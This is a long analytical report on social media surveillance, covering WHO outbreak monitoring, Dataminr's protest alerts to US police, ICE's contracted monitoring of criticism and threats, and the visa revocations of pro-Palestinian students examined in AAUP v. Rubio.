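WHO's EARS platform closed in January 2024, according to Wehrli, Irrgang and colleagues (2024), in *The role of the (in)accessibility of social media data for infodemic management*. They do not give the reason, but about 93% of its posts came from Twitter, which restricted access to its data in March 2023. The public health staff they interviewed relied mostly on Google Trends, supplemented by searches of private Facebook groups and old collections of tweets.

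The effect of EARS on decisions is hard to establish. Its developers report that it alerted analysts to worries about vaccine side effects and restrictions on movement, but they don't identify a policy that changed as a result. A similar WHO-hosted effort in Africa passes rumours to ministries and other organisations that can respond. According to Elrha's *Africa Infodemic Response Alliance (hosted by the World Health Organization)*, the effort's main difficulty is picking up offline talk and messages in closed apps such as WhatsApp, so the team adds reports from local partners and checks the results by hand.

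### Finding outbreaks in the news

WHO's second system, EIOS (Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources), is still running. It collects news reports, official websites and some social media, sorts them by keyword, and leaves health officers to decide what matters. By the end of 2025, 120 countries and 30 organisations and networks were using it, according to WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*. A new version with more AI features launched in October 2025, according to the EIOS newsletter (EIOS, 2025).

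Germany's public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, has tested EIOS more carefully than most users. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week evaluation in July 2023. The institute's officers screened articles from 56 chosen sources every working day, while an evaluator screened articles from more than 1,000. The team reported 20 possible health threats, using both EIOS and other channels.

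| | 56 sources | More than 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Threats captured on the day, out of 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Articles screened per threat | 76 | 2,222 |

At a minute per article, officers need about 19 hours to read the short list over the two weeks and nearly 600 hours to read the long one. By reading the long list, they would have found one more threat and gained about half a day. The short list they used was therefore the sensible choice, even though about 75 of every 76 articles on it were false alarms.

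The test could not identify threats that everyone had missed, because the 20 threats were ones the team itself had reported. It did show that only 35 of the 56 sources were still active in December 2023, and that EIOS had not marked most of the others as inactive.

*Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger case. Between June and October 2023, Korean officers narrowed 99,945 items on their EIOS dashboard to 2,844 that met their criteria, and then to 425 events that might threaten the country. They found eight events an average of 20 days before WHO posted them on its own sites, including dengue fever in Chad, which they detected 41 days earlier. This is good evidence of speed, although WHO may learn of an event before posting it. Korea learned of seven other events from WHO, and judged that a further five on WHO's list did not qualify.

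It is less certain whether earlier knowledge leads to earlier action. When Martín-Sánchez and colleagues asked six German officers whether threats found through EIOS led to public health action, two agreed, two disagreed and two were neutral. They disagreed partly over whether telling a ministry counts as action. Only 27 of the 223 threats that the team reported over six months reached the weekly teleconference with the state health authorities. In a testimonial on WHO's website, the World Organisation for Animal Health credits EIOS with roughly 10% to 15% of all official reports of exceptional animal health events. That effect is more concrete, but the figure comes from a satisfied user on the provider's own page.

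### Geofeedia and Dataminr

Police alerts became controversial in the United States in 2016. In October, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published a report on Geofeedia, a company whose software let police search social media posts by location, including posts from protests. Twitter, Facebook and Instagram cut off the company's access to their data.

Dataminr, a competitor, kept its access. It sells alerts about breaking events to newsrooms, companies, governments and the United Nations, and its product for police and other emergency services is called First Alert. Twitter supplied Dataminr with the "firehose", a live feed of every public tweet. Dataminr has told police forces that 30,000 people working around the clock could process only 1% of the data it takes in each day. Twitter also invested in the company, as did the CIA.

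That year the ACLU also investigated Dataminr's work for federal police, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported on its work for US spy agencies. The Intercept's *Police Surveilled George Floyd Protests With Help From Twitter-Affiliated Startup Dataminr* (2020) recounts that Twitter responded by calling the use of its data to track or profile protesters "absolutely unacceptable and prohibited". Twitter also said that Dataminr would end direct access for fusion centres, where US federal and local police share intelligence. Dataminr withdrew a mapping product from emergency services.

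### The alerts of 2020

Protests spread across the country after Minneapolis police killed George Floyd in May 2020. The Intercept obtained Dataminr's emails to the Minneapolis police through a public records request, along with internal company documents. Some alerts concerned damage or violence, but others did not. One passed on a tweet that read "Peaceful protest at Lake & Lyndale", and another reported protesters sitting in a street in front of security officers. Dataminr's staff added the block and street to a third alert, which relayed a bystander's tweet and photograph of a peaceful protest outside a stadium.

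The company also kept a schedule of dozens of upcoming protests, from Detroit to York, Pennsylvania, with their times and starting points. In its documents, it told staff to look for lethal force by police or protesters, arson, looting and damage to property. The documents do not show whether the schedule was for police, news clients or both. One alert, which police officers received in a feed meant for emergencies, repeated a discredited claim by the commentator Candace Owens that the investor George Soros was paying protesters, though it attributed the claim to her.

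Better software would not have prevented most of these alerts. A post about a peaceful protest is a correct result for a classifier designed to detect protests, even though it would be a false alarm for one designed to detect danger to the public. Making the protest classifier more accurate would send the police more alerts about peaceful protests.

Human analysts also worked alongside the software. In October, The Intercept (2020) reported company insiders' accounts of many analysts running constant keyword searches. The insiders described the result as racial profiling. Dataminr denied that its analysts were biased. Systematic figures on which neighbourhoods and groups appeared in the alerts would settle the question, but nobody has published any.

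### Is it surveillance?

Dataminr defends its alerts as news reporting. When The Intercept asked about a tweet giving the exact location of a group of protesters, a spokesperson said the company had flagged it because traffic was blocked, which a local news organisation would also cover. An executive told staff in a recorded meeting that the alerts save lives by helping people respond faster. He added that Dataminr also reports abuses by the police and that, unlike some competitors, it does not map users' connections or follow what a person says over time.

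A source with direct knowledge of the monitoring, who was otherwise scathing, agreed that Dataminr does not track individual protesters. But the source also said that police can search the alerts they have received for terms such as "#BLM" or "antifa". An alert may also include the original tweet, which can identify a person. Police can therefore use protest alerts to build files on people, whatever Dataminr's own policy. Police have also followed activists online in other ways. Freedom House describes an allegation that the Memphis police created a fake Facebook profile to befriend racial justice activists in 2016 and 2017.

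The argument that the posts are public is weaker, because although anyone could have read any one of them, only a company with the whole feed could pick them out from hundreds of millions. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies police technology, told The Intercept that passing information about protesters to the police is surveillance even if the sender calls it news. A newspaper may print the same facts about a march, but its reporters, unlike the police, cannot arrest anyone there.

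### Los Angeles and Philadelphia

The Los Angeles police told The Intercept in 2020 that they had tried Dataminr without signing a contract. That autumn they tested another tool, ABTShield, which collected millions of tweets from across the United States in two months. Many of the posts were about protests for police reform, according to documents obtained by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

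By October 2023 the department was receiving Dataminr's alerts. The Intercept (2025) reviewed the department's emails up to April 2024 and counted more than 50 protests, including demonstrations about the war in Gaza. Dataminr had flagged at least a dozen of them in advance. Some alerts arrived through feeds with names such as "LA demonstrations" and "LA unrest". Before a rally outside the Israeli consulate on 14 October 2023, a Dataminr account manager emailed three officers the time, the place and a link to a professor's tweet. Thousands attended, and local media described them as peaceful.

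The records also contain ordinary errors. Dataminr forwarded tweets by Taylor Swift fans angry at the ticket seller Ticketmaster under the heading "L.A. Threats and Disruptions". The department received notices of protests in Chicago, Philadelphia, Boston and Oregon, either by choice or by mistake. Talia Jane, a journalist whose posts appeared in the alerts, said that Dataminr had blamed protesters for closing a Manhattan road that the New York police had closed.

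The Intercept could not establish whether officers acted on any of this. But a protest alert can now have more serious consequences, since immigration agents have begun detaining foreign students who helped organise such protests.

A case from Philadelphia shows how police may interpret the posts they collect. In December 2025 the city's fusion centre, using material it had compiled itself, warned other agencies that "domestic violent extremists" were likely to be interested in attacking AI data centres. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained the bulletin and describe it in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*. The bulletin's evidence included a user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme, and references to the anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*. The centre admitted that it had no specific information about plans in the area,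 yet it listed disruptive but constitutionally protected protest as an indicator of risk.

### A rule against alerts on protests

In 2020, Twitter's rules for developers barred the use of its data for "tracking, alerting, or monitoring sensitive events", and gave protests, rallies and community organising meetings as examples. First Alert was sending police alerts about protests, but Twitter said that the product complied with its policy, and saw a benefit to society in using public tweets for news alerts, emergency response and disaster relief. Neither Twitter nor First Alert's maker explained how it defined surveillance.

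In ACLU of Northern California's *Letter to Twitter re Dataminr and surveillance*, four civil rights groups asked Twitter to investigate and to stop its developers from doing business with law enforcement. Dataminr remained an official partner after Twitter became X. When The Intercept asked in 2025 how the alerts to Los Angeles were consistent with the ban on monitoring protests, neither X nor Dataminr replied.

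The rule was easy to leave unenforced. Only the platform could enforce it, and the platform earned money from the customer. The people whose posts reached the police had no way of finding out. Journalists learned of the alerts from public records requests and leaks, sometimes more than a year after the event.

X's prices, which already limit election researchers, have had more effect than its rule. Wehrli and colleagues cite reports that commercial access can cost tens of thousands of dollars a month, too much for most public health institutes but not for Dataminr. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires large platforms to give researchers some access, but in March 2024 it was still unclear what data they would get.

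### What nobody has measured

The case for police alerts is plausible. People post about fires and shootings as they happen, sometimes before any news outlet reports them, and a few minutes can matter to someone who is bleeding. Officers approaching a shooting are safer if they know there is a second gunman. Even at a peaceful march, police may need to divert traffic or keep hostile groups apart.

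The benefit is plausible, but the Brennan Center's *Social Media* (2019) argues that there is little evidence that social media monitoring by the authorities is effective. The documents on Dataminr do not settle the question. They show that false alarms and alerts on peaceful protests occurred, but not what share of all alerts they made up. Fifty protests in about seven months would be a small share of several thousand alerts but a large share of a few hundred. The documents also do not show how often Dataminr's alerts came before an emergency call, how many emergencies it missed, or what officers did differently because of an alert.

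The German study of EIOS shows that an agency can learn much of this from a small test. For two weeks, a police department could log every alert, whether the event was real, whether emergency dispatchers already knew of it, and what officers did. It could record alerts about lawful assemblies separately and assess what it would have lost without them. That assessment matters most, because an agency can switch off a "demonstrations" feed and keep the one for fires.

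## The US immigration agency's plan to count criticism of itself

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants, has asked for a count of criticism of itself. In a 15-page statement of objectives for possible contractors, ICE lists the statistics it wants in regular reports on social media. The first is the total number of "negative references to ICE". The next three are counts of threats against senior leaders, against other employees, and against facilities and operations.

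ICE says the monitoring is meant to protect its staff. It describes two years of rising threats, many made online, followed by physical attacks on its buildings and employees' homes. The contractor must watch for threats to at least 12 senior leaders (and, on request, their immediate families), to the workforce and facilities in general, and to any employee, site or operation that ICE names.

Apart from the senior leaders' tier, the contractor has to look for "disruptions" to ICE's operations, a much wider category than danger to staff. A crowd blocking the gate of a detention centre disrupts operations, and a neighbour who posts that agents are on the street may do so too, because people then stay indoors.

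### What the contractor must supply

ICE wants the contractor to monitor all social media activity in real time, including foreign sites and the dark web, and to search message boards, court records, police reports and vehicle records. The list of required platforms includes Vine and StumbleUpon, both of which had closed years earlier, so ICE probably copied part of it from an older document. The contractor must alert ICE immediately to imminent threats and deliver a report by 11 a.m. every day, even when it has found nothing.

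Some of this output describes opinion as a whole. The contractor has to sort posts by sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and chart the results by time of day, week or month. The daily report also includes a running total of posts supplied, broken down by platform, which restarts each October.

ICE does not define "negative reference". If the term means negative sentiment, the total will include angry posts that defend agents against protesters. Labelling the tweets about Brett Kavanaugh by tone led to the same mistake. If the term means a stance against ICE, the contractor needs software that can identify whom the author is criticising.

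The total would also depend heavily on what ICE does. After an ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, any accurate count of criticism would have risen sharply, whether or not anyone had become more dangerous.

A count of criticism could still help to protect staff if ICE used it to calculate the number of threats per critical post. If threats and criticism both double, critics are no more likely to make threats than before, although ICE may need more guards. ICE asks for the volume of posts as context, but not for this rate.

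The rest of the output concerns individuals.

| Subject | What ICE wants |
|---|---|
| Accounts | Match a user's accounts on different platforms |
| Identity | Search the internet with a photograph, using facial recognition |
| Location | Find a person's specific location, beyond any place tag on a post |
| Deleted material | Find out whether a user has deleted messages, and supply them |
| Associates | Chart a person's links to other possible threats |
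| Browsing | Find out which websites a user visited before making a threat |
| Psychology | Provide "psychological profiles" |

ICE ties facial recognition and browsing records to people who make threats, but sets no such condition on account matching, deleted messages or psychological profiles. The entry on profiles is three words long, with nothing about who is qualified to write one or what evidence it needs.

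Once the contractor identifies a threat, ICE can ask for a report on the person within 24 hours. The report should contain, where available, their full name, date of birth, Social Security number, addresses, phone numbers, employer, vehicle registration and criminal history. If the contractor cannot name the person, it supplies clues such as a possible school, relatives or associates. It must also explain how it identified the person, which is a useful safeguard against misidentification. Anyone who has previously produced "adverse findings" continues to be monitored.

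### When sympathy becomes a sign of danger

ICE defines "geo-locating" in the document but never defines "threat". It asks the contractor to identify people whose language "has reached a level of concern" without saying what that level is.

When the contractor decides that someone has made a threat, it searches their earlier posts for other threats, a tendency to violence, and signs that they might carry out the threat. ICE's examples of such signs include pictures of weapons, references to violent acts, and "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies".

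It makes sense to look at the history of someone who has threatened to shoot an agent, and a photograph of a new rifle would make this more urgent. But empathy with a group that has violent tendencies is an opinion. ICE does not say who decides which groups have such tendencies, so a person who sympathises with a protest movement could meet this criterion if a few marchers once threw stones. References to violent acts are even more common among critics of ICE, since a post condemning the killing of Renee Good contains one.

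Signs that are common among harmless people are poor at picking out dangerous ones. Suppose that the contractor looks for $k$ signs, and that each has a chance $s$ of turning up somewhere in a harmless person's posts. If the signs are independent, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

If each of seven signs has a 10% chance of appearing, the chance that at least one appears is 52%. Real signs overlap, which lowers the figure, but a longer posting history and recovered deleted posts raise it.

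Suppose that 90% of dangerous people show at least one sign, and that 1% of the people under review are dangerous. Among 10,000 people, the search would pick out 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 5,150 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the people it picked out would be dangerous, compared with 1% of everyone under review. Threats are so rare that most flags are already false alarms. This second check would clear fewer than half of the harmless people and add apparent evidence against the rest.

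The word "disruption" also affects the error rate, by changing what counts as an error. Suppose that of 1,000 flagged posts, 10 threaten violence, 390 announce protests or report where agents are, and 600 are merely angry. Precision is 1% if only violence counts as a threat and 40% if disruption does too, so a contractor could report an improvement without finding any additional dangerous people.

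ICE does not ask how many of the people the contractor reported turned out to be harmless, and it sets no accuracy target that would reveal such errors. It also lets the contractor write its own quality control plan. The EMBERS protest forecasts, by contrast, had yearly targets and an outside scorer.

### The limits ICE sets

The contractor may read only material that is open to the general public. It may not enter restricted sites, use software to get around access controls, interact with the people whose posts it reads, or take over a real person's online identity. These rules would forbid the contractor from befriending activists through a fake account, as the Memphis police allegedly did. ICE also reserves the right to audit the contractor's tools for compliance with the contract and with privacy regulations, and expects to do so monthly, quarterly and yearly.

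These rules govern how the contractor obtains posts and protects the data, but none requires it to discard lawful criticism or to stop monitoring someone whose supposed threat proves to be a joke.

At least one requirement is also hard to meet within the rules. Browsing histories are not public, so a contractor would presumably have to buy data to learn which websites someone had visited before making a threat. ICE leaves room for this by listing "available proprietary sources" among those the contractor must use.

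### From request to use

ICE posted its request on 26 November 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, and asked for replies by 6 January 2025, according to *Threat Risk & Monitoring Services*, an entry in HigherGov's database of US government contracts. The monitoring predates the request. ICE planned the new contract to succeed one worth up to $6,028,416 that ran from March 2020 to September 2025, according to HigherGov's *Internet Based Threat Risk Mitigation and Monitoring Services* (2025).

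Most public attention came two years later. On 1 December 2026, the *Christian Science Monitor* and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, published an investigation of two later ICE documents. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) describes them as instructions to contractors from May 2025 and a privacy assessment from August 2025.

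The May document is a fuller version of the 2024 request. Focal News' *ICE Plans Real-Time Social Media Surveillance, Berkeley Investigation Reveals* (2026) reports that it runs to 36 pages and still includes facial recognition, deleted posts and psychological profiles. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reports that contractors were to flag negative references in daily summaries and to track a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months. ICE's 2024 request did not explicitly tie sentiment to individual users. Measuring one person's anger has all the weaknesses of measuring public anger, and the errors cannot average out across many people.

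A US agency uses a privacy impact assessment to state what personal data a system collects, why, and under what safeguards. In this one, ICE allows two of its units to monitor public posts continuously, take screenshots and write daily intelligence reports, according to an extract from the *Monitor*'s article that the forum user lamplighter (2026) posted on Drudge Retort. The units are Homeland Security Investigations, which handles criminal cases, and the Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), which ordered the threat monitoring. ICE states that it will not directly notify people whose posts it captures, and that they can avoid collection only by not posting or by restricting who sees their posts.

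ICE also states in the assessment that every tool the two units use runs searches built on "threat-based keywords", YAC News reports. That is difficult to reconcile with a count of negative references, because such searches would find only the criticism that contains threatening words, and the total would be a poor measure of how much criticism there is. Searching for ICE's name would find the critics, but it would go beyond what ICE described.

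| Date | Document or event | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to September 2025 | Earlier monitoring contract | ICE was already buying this kind of service |
| November 2024 | Statement of objectives | ICE requested the count of negative references, the profiles and the reports on individuals |
| May 2025 | Work statement for contractors | ICE requested the tracking of individual users' emotions |
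| August 2025 | Privacy impact assessment | ICE authorised two units to monitor public posts continuously |
| September 2025 | Order to Amivero | ICE bought threat monitoring and vulnerability assessments |
| August 2026 | *Wall Street Journal* investigation | Contractors were producing daily reports, alerts and files on individuals |

ICE awarded the September order to Amivero, a small software company in Virginia, over 15 other bidders. The order is worth up to $8,186,089 if ICE extends it to September 2028, and ICE had committed $3.4 million by October 2025, according to HigherGov (2025). Amivero subcontracted the work to the consulting firm Guidehouse, the *Journal* found. ICE also paid another company, Barbaricum, for 30 days of the same service, according to Federal Compass' *ICE Office of Professional Responsibility Awarded Contracts*. The procurement entries describe the service only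 in general terms, so they do not prove that Amivero supplies everything on ICE's list.

The best evidence of actual use comes from Hannah Critchfield, a *Journal* reporter who described her investigation in PBS's *ICE Is Watching* (2026). Contractors monitor the public internet around the clock and send ICE daily reports and emergency alerts. For example, they might warn agents that a group alerting residents to immigration raids is unusually active in an area. They also compile files on people whose posts they consider potentially threatening. The files include each person's home address, date of birth, Social Security number, vehicle registration and criminal history, where the contractors can find them. ICE asked for nearly the same details in 2024.

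Critchfield did not describe sentiment totals or psychological profiles. Those remain things that ICE requested, without public evidence that anyone has delivered them.

One file came to light in June 2026, when two OPR agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea at the New York polling station where she was working. According to the *Journal*'s account, quoted in Techdirt's *The Fake Free Speech President Has Unleashed ICE On Its Critics*, the agents had screenshots from her Instagram account, her address and date of birth, and what looked like a photograph of her from airport security. They asked her to remove a January post about Jonathan Ross, the agent who shot Renee Good, and to sign a letter acknowledging that she might have broken the law. She refused, and prosecutors have not charged her.

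The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, alleges that Gonyea published Ross's home address, which she denies. The department showed Critchfield a redacted screenshot of a post that Gonyea could not find in her account, in her deleted items or in her data from Meta, Instagram's owner. Deleted posts can disappear from all three after 30 days, and the agents came five months after the alleged post. If a contractor took the screenshot in January, that would explain why DHS has a post she cannot find, but Gonyea has no way to check this. She has filed a public records request for the evidence.

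In June 2026 federal officials acknowledged collecting information on some protesters but denied keeping a database that tracks US citizens (Joffe-Block, 2026, *ICE denies having a protester database*). Both statements could be accurate. ICE asked for its reports as PDF or Microsoft Office files, which it keeps as federal records. An agent can search a folder of daily reports full of names, though the folder may not technically be a database.

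### Zignal and Fivecast

ICE and its sister agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), also buy monitoring software that their own staff can use.

Zignal Labs sells a social listening platform. In a procurement forecast (HigherGov, *Zignal*, 2025), ICE describes the platform as analysing billions of public data points in real time and calls it critical to the work of Homeland Security Investigations. The forecast also includes what looks like a sales pitch to companies that want to see who is talking about them in online media. ICE expected to pay between $2 million and $5 million for three years, but it signed a five-year, $5.7 million contract through the reseller Carahsoft, according to Truthout's *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program*.

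The Australian company Fivecast sells Onyx, which is designed to investigate particular people. ICE's contract for it was worth up to $4,186,180.50 and ran from September 2023 to September 2026. HigherGov's *Fivecast--Recompete* (2026) records that ICE planned a successor contract worth $2 million to $5 million.

CBP has used Onyx for longer. 404 Media's *The A.I. Surveillance Tool DHS Uses to Detect 'Sentiment and Emotion'* lists CBP payments totaling about $3.4 million between August 2019 and September 2022. It also describes Fivecast's demonstration of the software on the Boogaloo movement, a far-right paramilitary network. The user enters phrases such as "civil war 2", picks one of the accounts the software finds, collects everything available from it and maps its connections. Onyx can also chart anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise over time. One sample chart shows a target's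 anger and disgust peaking in early 2020.

CBP says these purchases help it investigate terrorism, trafficking, cross-border crime and threats to infrastructure. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU called the emotion analysis "junk science". That is too sweeping for the technology in general, since researchers can use emotion labels to estimate how angry a large set of posts sounds. It is fairer for a chart about one person, which an investigator could mistake for a record of that person's feelings.

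CBP's descriptions of how it uses Onyx do not quite agree. In a 2023 document, it wrote that Onyx would improve its "targeting, analysis and vetting capabilities". When it published the document in April 2025, it told 404 Media that it used neither Onyx nor Dataminr for vetting or for processing travel applications, according to *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media*. CBP may have meant something narrower by "vetting" in the second statement, but it did not elaborate.

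ICE also plans to use social media to find immigrants it wants to remove, a separate project from its monitoring of threats and criticism. Its deportation branch sought contractors to help with this in an October 2025 draft, *Lead Development and Open-Source Intelligence / Social Media Contract* (2025). In total, ICE spent $258 million on surveillance technology and consultants in Donald Trump's first full year back in office, 57% more than a year earlier, by the *Journal*'s count.

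### ICE's case and its critics

Immigration officers do face real threats online. Critchfield, whose reporting is critical of the programme, told PBS that nobody disputes the level of online hostility towards them. She also said that the government had convicted people it found this way. A court convicted an Oklahoma man who had threatened on X to kill federal agents. Another court convicted two women of stalking after they livestreamed themselves following an agent to his street in the Los Angeles area. Both women said they had expected him to lead them to a raid.

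DHS says it investigates all credible threats to its officers and their families. It calls any claim that it is trying to suppress free speech "categorically FALSE" and denies conducting mass surveillance. It reports that since Trump returned to office, assaults on officers have risen by 1,300%, vehicle attacks by 3,200% and death threats by 8,000%.

An 8,000% increase means 81 times as many threats. That could be a rise from 2 to 162 or from 200 to 16,200, which would justify very different programmes. DHS withheld the yearly count of death threats when reporters asked for it, according to YAC News. An official said in a court declaration that OPR investigated at least 131 incidents of doxxing and threats against staff between January 2025 and March 2026, about two a week, according to a *Journal* report quoted in Talking Points Memo's *ICE's Round-the-Clock Digital Dragnet*.

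That figure is difficult to interpret. Doxxing usually means publishing someone's private details, but DHS now applies the word to posting footage of an officer at work, so some of the 131 incidents may be videos of arrests. Lawyers told Critchfield that even publishing an address is a crime only if whoever publishes it intends harm, which is hard to prove.

Lauren Regan, a civil rights lawyer who has represented several people ICE investigated over their posts, said the cases she had seen involved rude remarks and "nothing that comes close to true threats". Her clients are not a random sample, since people who have made serious threats may go to criminal defence lawyers instead. But Reddit's experience was similar. DHS demanded that the company identify 11 users who had criticised federal actions, and withdrew every demand after Reddit objected. These demands were a small part of a wider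 legal fight over efforts to identify ICE's anonymous critics.

Defence lawyers suspect that the investigations are meant to intimidate, because so few lead to charges. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), quoted in its *Inside ICE's plan to monitor 'all social media activities'*, thinks that ICE is using threats as an excuse to go after people who say things it dislikes. A low charge rate does not prove either claim, since police investigate many threats that turn out to be empty. Visits to people whose posts contained no threat would be stronger evidence. Regan describes such visits, but DHS denies them.

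Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief privacy officer at DHS, told the *Monitor* that threats against agents cannot justify the "wholesale monitoring and collection of personal information". Her argument does not depend on ICE's motives, and the convictions partly support it. A contractor could find a threat to kill agents, or a livestream of an agent's street, by searching for threats and for the names and addresses of staff, without counting negative references or recording anyone's moods.

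ICE's request also includes a protective service that would work without the sentiment scores or the count of criticism. Every month, the contractor must find out what a stranger could learn online about senior staff and their families, including addresses, phone numbers and daily routines, so that ICE can have it removed. This protects them from attackers who give no warning, whom social media monitoring would not detect.

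OPR, the office chosen to run the programme, is ICE's internal watchdog, and its main job is to investigate misconduct by the agency's employees. Someone who posts a video of an agent beating a detainee is a potential witness, but the same post could enter the daily report as a negative reference or, under DHS's definition, as doxxing. That person would have good reason to hesitate before contacting OPR. People who think the monitoring itself has gone too far face the same difficulty, because OPR also investigates misconduct by contractors.

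## Visa holders' posts, the courts and self-censorship

Foreign students and permanent residents (green card holders) risk far more than US citizens by posting the same things, because ICE can question citizens about their posts but cannot deport them. In March 2025, immigration agents began arresting some of these students and residents after they protested or wrote about the war in Gaza. Professors sued, and the trial showed in unusual detail how officials used articles, posts and lists of names to decide whom to arrest.

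### Catch and Revoke

On 28 February 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable titled "Catch and Revoke" to more than 200 diplomatic posts. He told consular officers to monitor visa holders through the government's law enforcement systems, even after they had entered the United States, and generally to revoke the visa of anyone caught misusing it.

The claim that AI was involved comes from Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025), published a week later. Unnamed senior officials described AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts, meant to find people who appeared to support Hamas or other groups that the US designates as terrorist. The State Department did not comment directly, according to KSL's *State Department to reportedly use AI to revoke visas of students*, and the Washington Examiner reported that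 the department would not discuss its use of AI.

The trial produced firmer evidence about a parallel effort at DHS, which a federal judge in Boston describes in *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025). In early March, DHS leaders told the intelligence office of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) to review the names on the website of Canary Mission, an anonymous group that profiles people it accuses of hating the United States, Israel or Jews. The site listed more than 5,000 people, and HSI moved analysts from its counterterrorism, counterintelligence and cybercrime units to review the names quickly. Because there were so many, the analysts wrote reports only on people who had taken part in protests, 100 to 200 in all.

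HSI then sent referral letters to the State Department. John Armstrong, its most senior consular official, could revoke a visa himself or recommend that Rubio declare a permanent resident deportable. The HSI official who signed the letters approved every referral that reached him, according to the American Association of University Professors' *Plaintiffs-Appellees'/Cross-Appellants' Principal and Response Brief* (2026).

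AI does not appear in Young's findings of fact, and the arrests whose origins are known began with a website and a team of analysts. The reported AI reviews may still have happened, since the evidence centred on five people whose names reached the State Department through HSI.

### Five files

The exhibits that the judge relied on became public in 2026, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts granted requests from the *New York Times*, The Intercept and others to unseal them (*Memorandum and Order*, 2026). The table shows the situation in mid-2025.

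| Person | Status | Main material in the file | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud Khalil, Columbia | Permanent resident | News articles, posts and a Canary Mission profile about his role in protests | Agents arrested him on 8 March; a court later issued an injunction in his favour |
| Yunseo Chung, Columbia | Permanent resident | Charges from a protest at Barnard College; social media posts | A court barred agents from detaining her before they could arrest her |
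| Badar Khan Suri, Georgetown | Exchange visa | Articles and Instagram posts; his father-in-law, a senior Hamas figure | Agents arrested him on 17 March; a judge granted bail in May |
| Rümeysa Öztürk, Tufts | Student visa | An opinion article she co-wrote; a Canary Mission profile | Agents arrested her on 25 March; a judge freed her in May |
| Mohsen Mahdawi, Columbia | Permanent resident | News articles, posts and a television appearance | Agents arrested him on 14 April, after his citizenship test; a judge granted bail that month |

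Some of these files included allegations of misconduct as well as opinions. Police had charged Chung with trespass and obstruction, and Armstrong's memo on Mahdawi repeated an accusation that he had told protesters to push pro-Israel students. Öztürk's file contained no such allegations. Her article urged Tufts to sell its investments in companies tied to Israel, and she belonged to a group whose demands overlapped with those of a student group Tufts had suspended.

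Stuart Wilson, a State Department official, wrote that HSI had supplied no evidence that Öztürk had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported a terrorist organisation. He recommended revoking her visa anyway, under the department's general discretion. Armstrong did so the same day, and agents arrested Öztürk four days later. Human review is the usual defence of automated screening, but it did not protect her even though the reviewer spotted the false alarm.

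Armstrong testified that he had thought long and hard about Öztürk and had relied on her actions and associations, not her words. Young believed him but pointed out that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects protest and association as well as speech.

The officials had no agreed definition of what they were looking for. HSI's intelligence chief, Peter Hatch, said nobody had defined "supporting terrorist organizations" for his analysts. Armstrong had received no guidance on what counts as antisemitism and understood it to include prejudice against Israel. According to the department's website, however, criticism of Israel like that of any other country is not antisemitic. Software would have had the same problem, because hostility to Israel's government, sympathy for Palestinians and support for Hamas are three different stances.

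It is also unclear how many people lost visas over their opinions. Rubio said in late March that his department had revoked at least 300. In a cable that May, the department reported 150% more revocations between 1 March and 15 April than in the same weeks of 2024. But that figure covers revocations for any reason, and Rubio said in April that most cancelled student visas were for unrelated offences such as drunk driving.

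### Who can sue over monitoring

US officials generally need no warrant to read posts that are open to the public, but the First Amendment forbids them to punish people for their viewpoints. Someone who merely suspects that officials are reading their posts has trouble challenging the practice in federal court, because they must show that it injured them, a requirement called standing.

The leading case is *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). After riots in the late 1960s, US Army intelligence agents attended public meetings, clipped newspapers and stored reports on civilians' politics in a computer data bank. Arlo Tatum and other activists sued, arguing that the programme's existence discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court rejected the suit by five votes to four without deciding whether the programme was lawful. The Army had taken no action against the plaintiffs, and the majority held that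 fear alone was no substitute for "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm".

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court made such suits even harder. Lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications. They said they now had to travel to speak to their contacts safely. The majority held that people cannot create an injury by spending money to avoid surveillance that may never reach them.

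These rulings protect secret monitoring best, because the people affected cannot show that it affected them. Later plaintiffs have therefore looked for something the government did beyond monitoring, such as an arrest, a threat or a demand for their names. They also try to show that they belong to the group the government targets and that they held back from saying or doing something specific.

### AAUP v. Rubio

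The AAUP and the Middle East Studies Association (MESA) sued on 25 March 2025, the day agents arrested Öztürk. They argued that the government was deporting people for pro-Palestinian views and that its threats had silenced their noncitizen members.

Three professors, all permanent residents, supplied most of the evidence of harm. Nadje Al-Ali of Brown University cancelled overseas trips, stopped work on an article about Hamas and Israel, and stayed away from protests. Megan Hyska of Northwestern shelved an article she had drafted criticising the administration. Bernhard Nickel of Harvard stopped signing public letters and cancelled a visit to his terminally ill brother abroad. MESA also reported markedly fewer submissions to its annual meeting.

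Three witnesses chosen by the plaintiffs cannot show how widespread self-censorship was. But their accounts are stronger evidence than a general statement of unease, because the witnesses named specific things they had given up, government lawyers could cross-examine them, and Hyska's unpublished draft became an exhibit.

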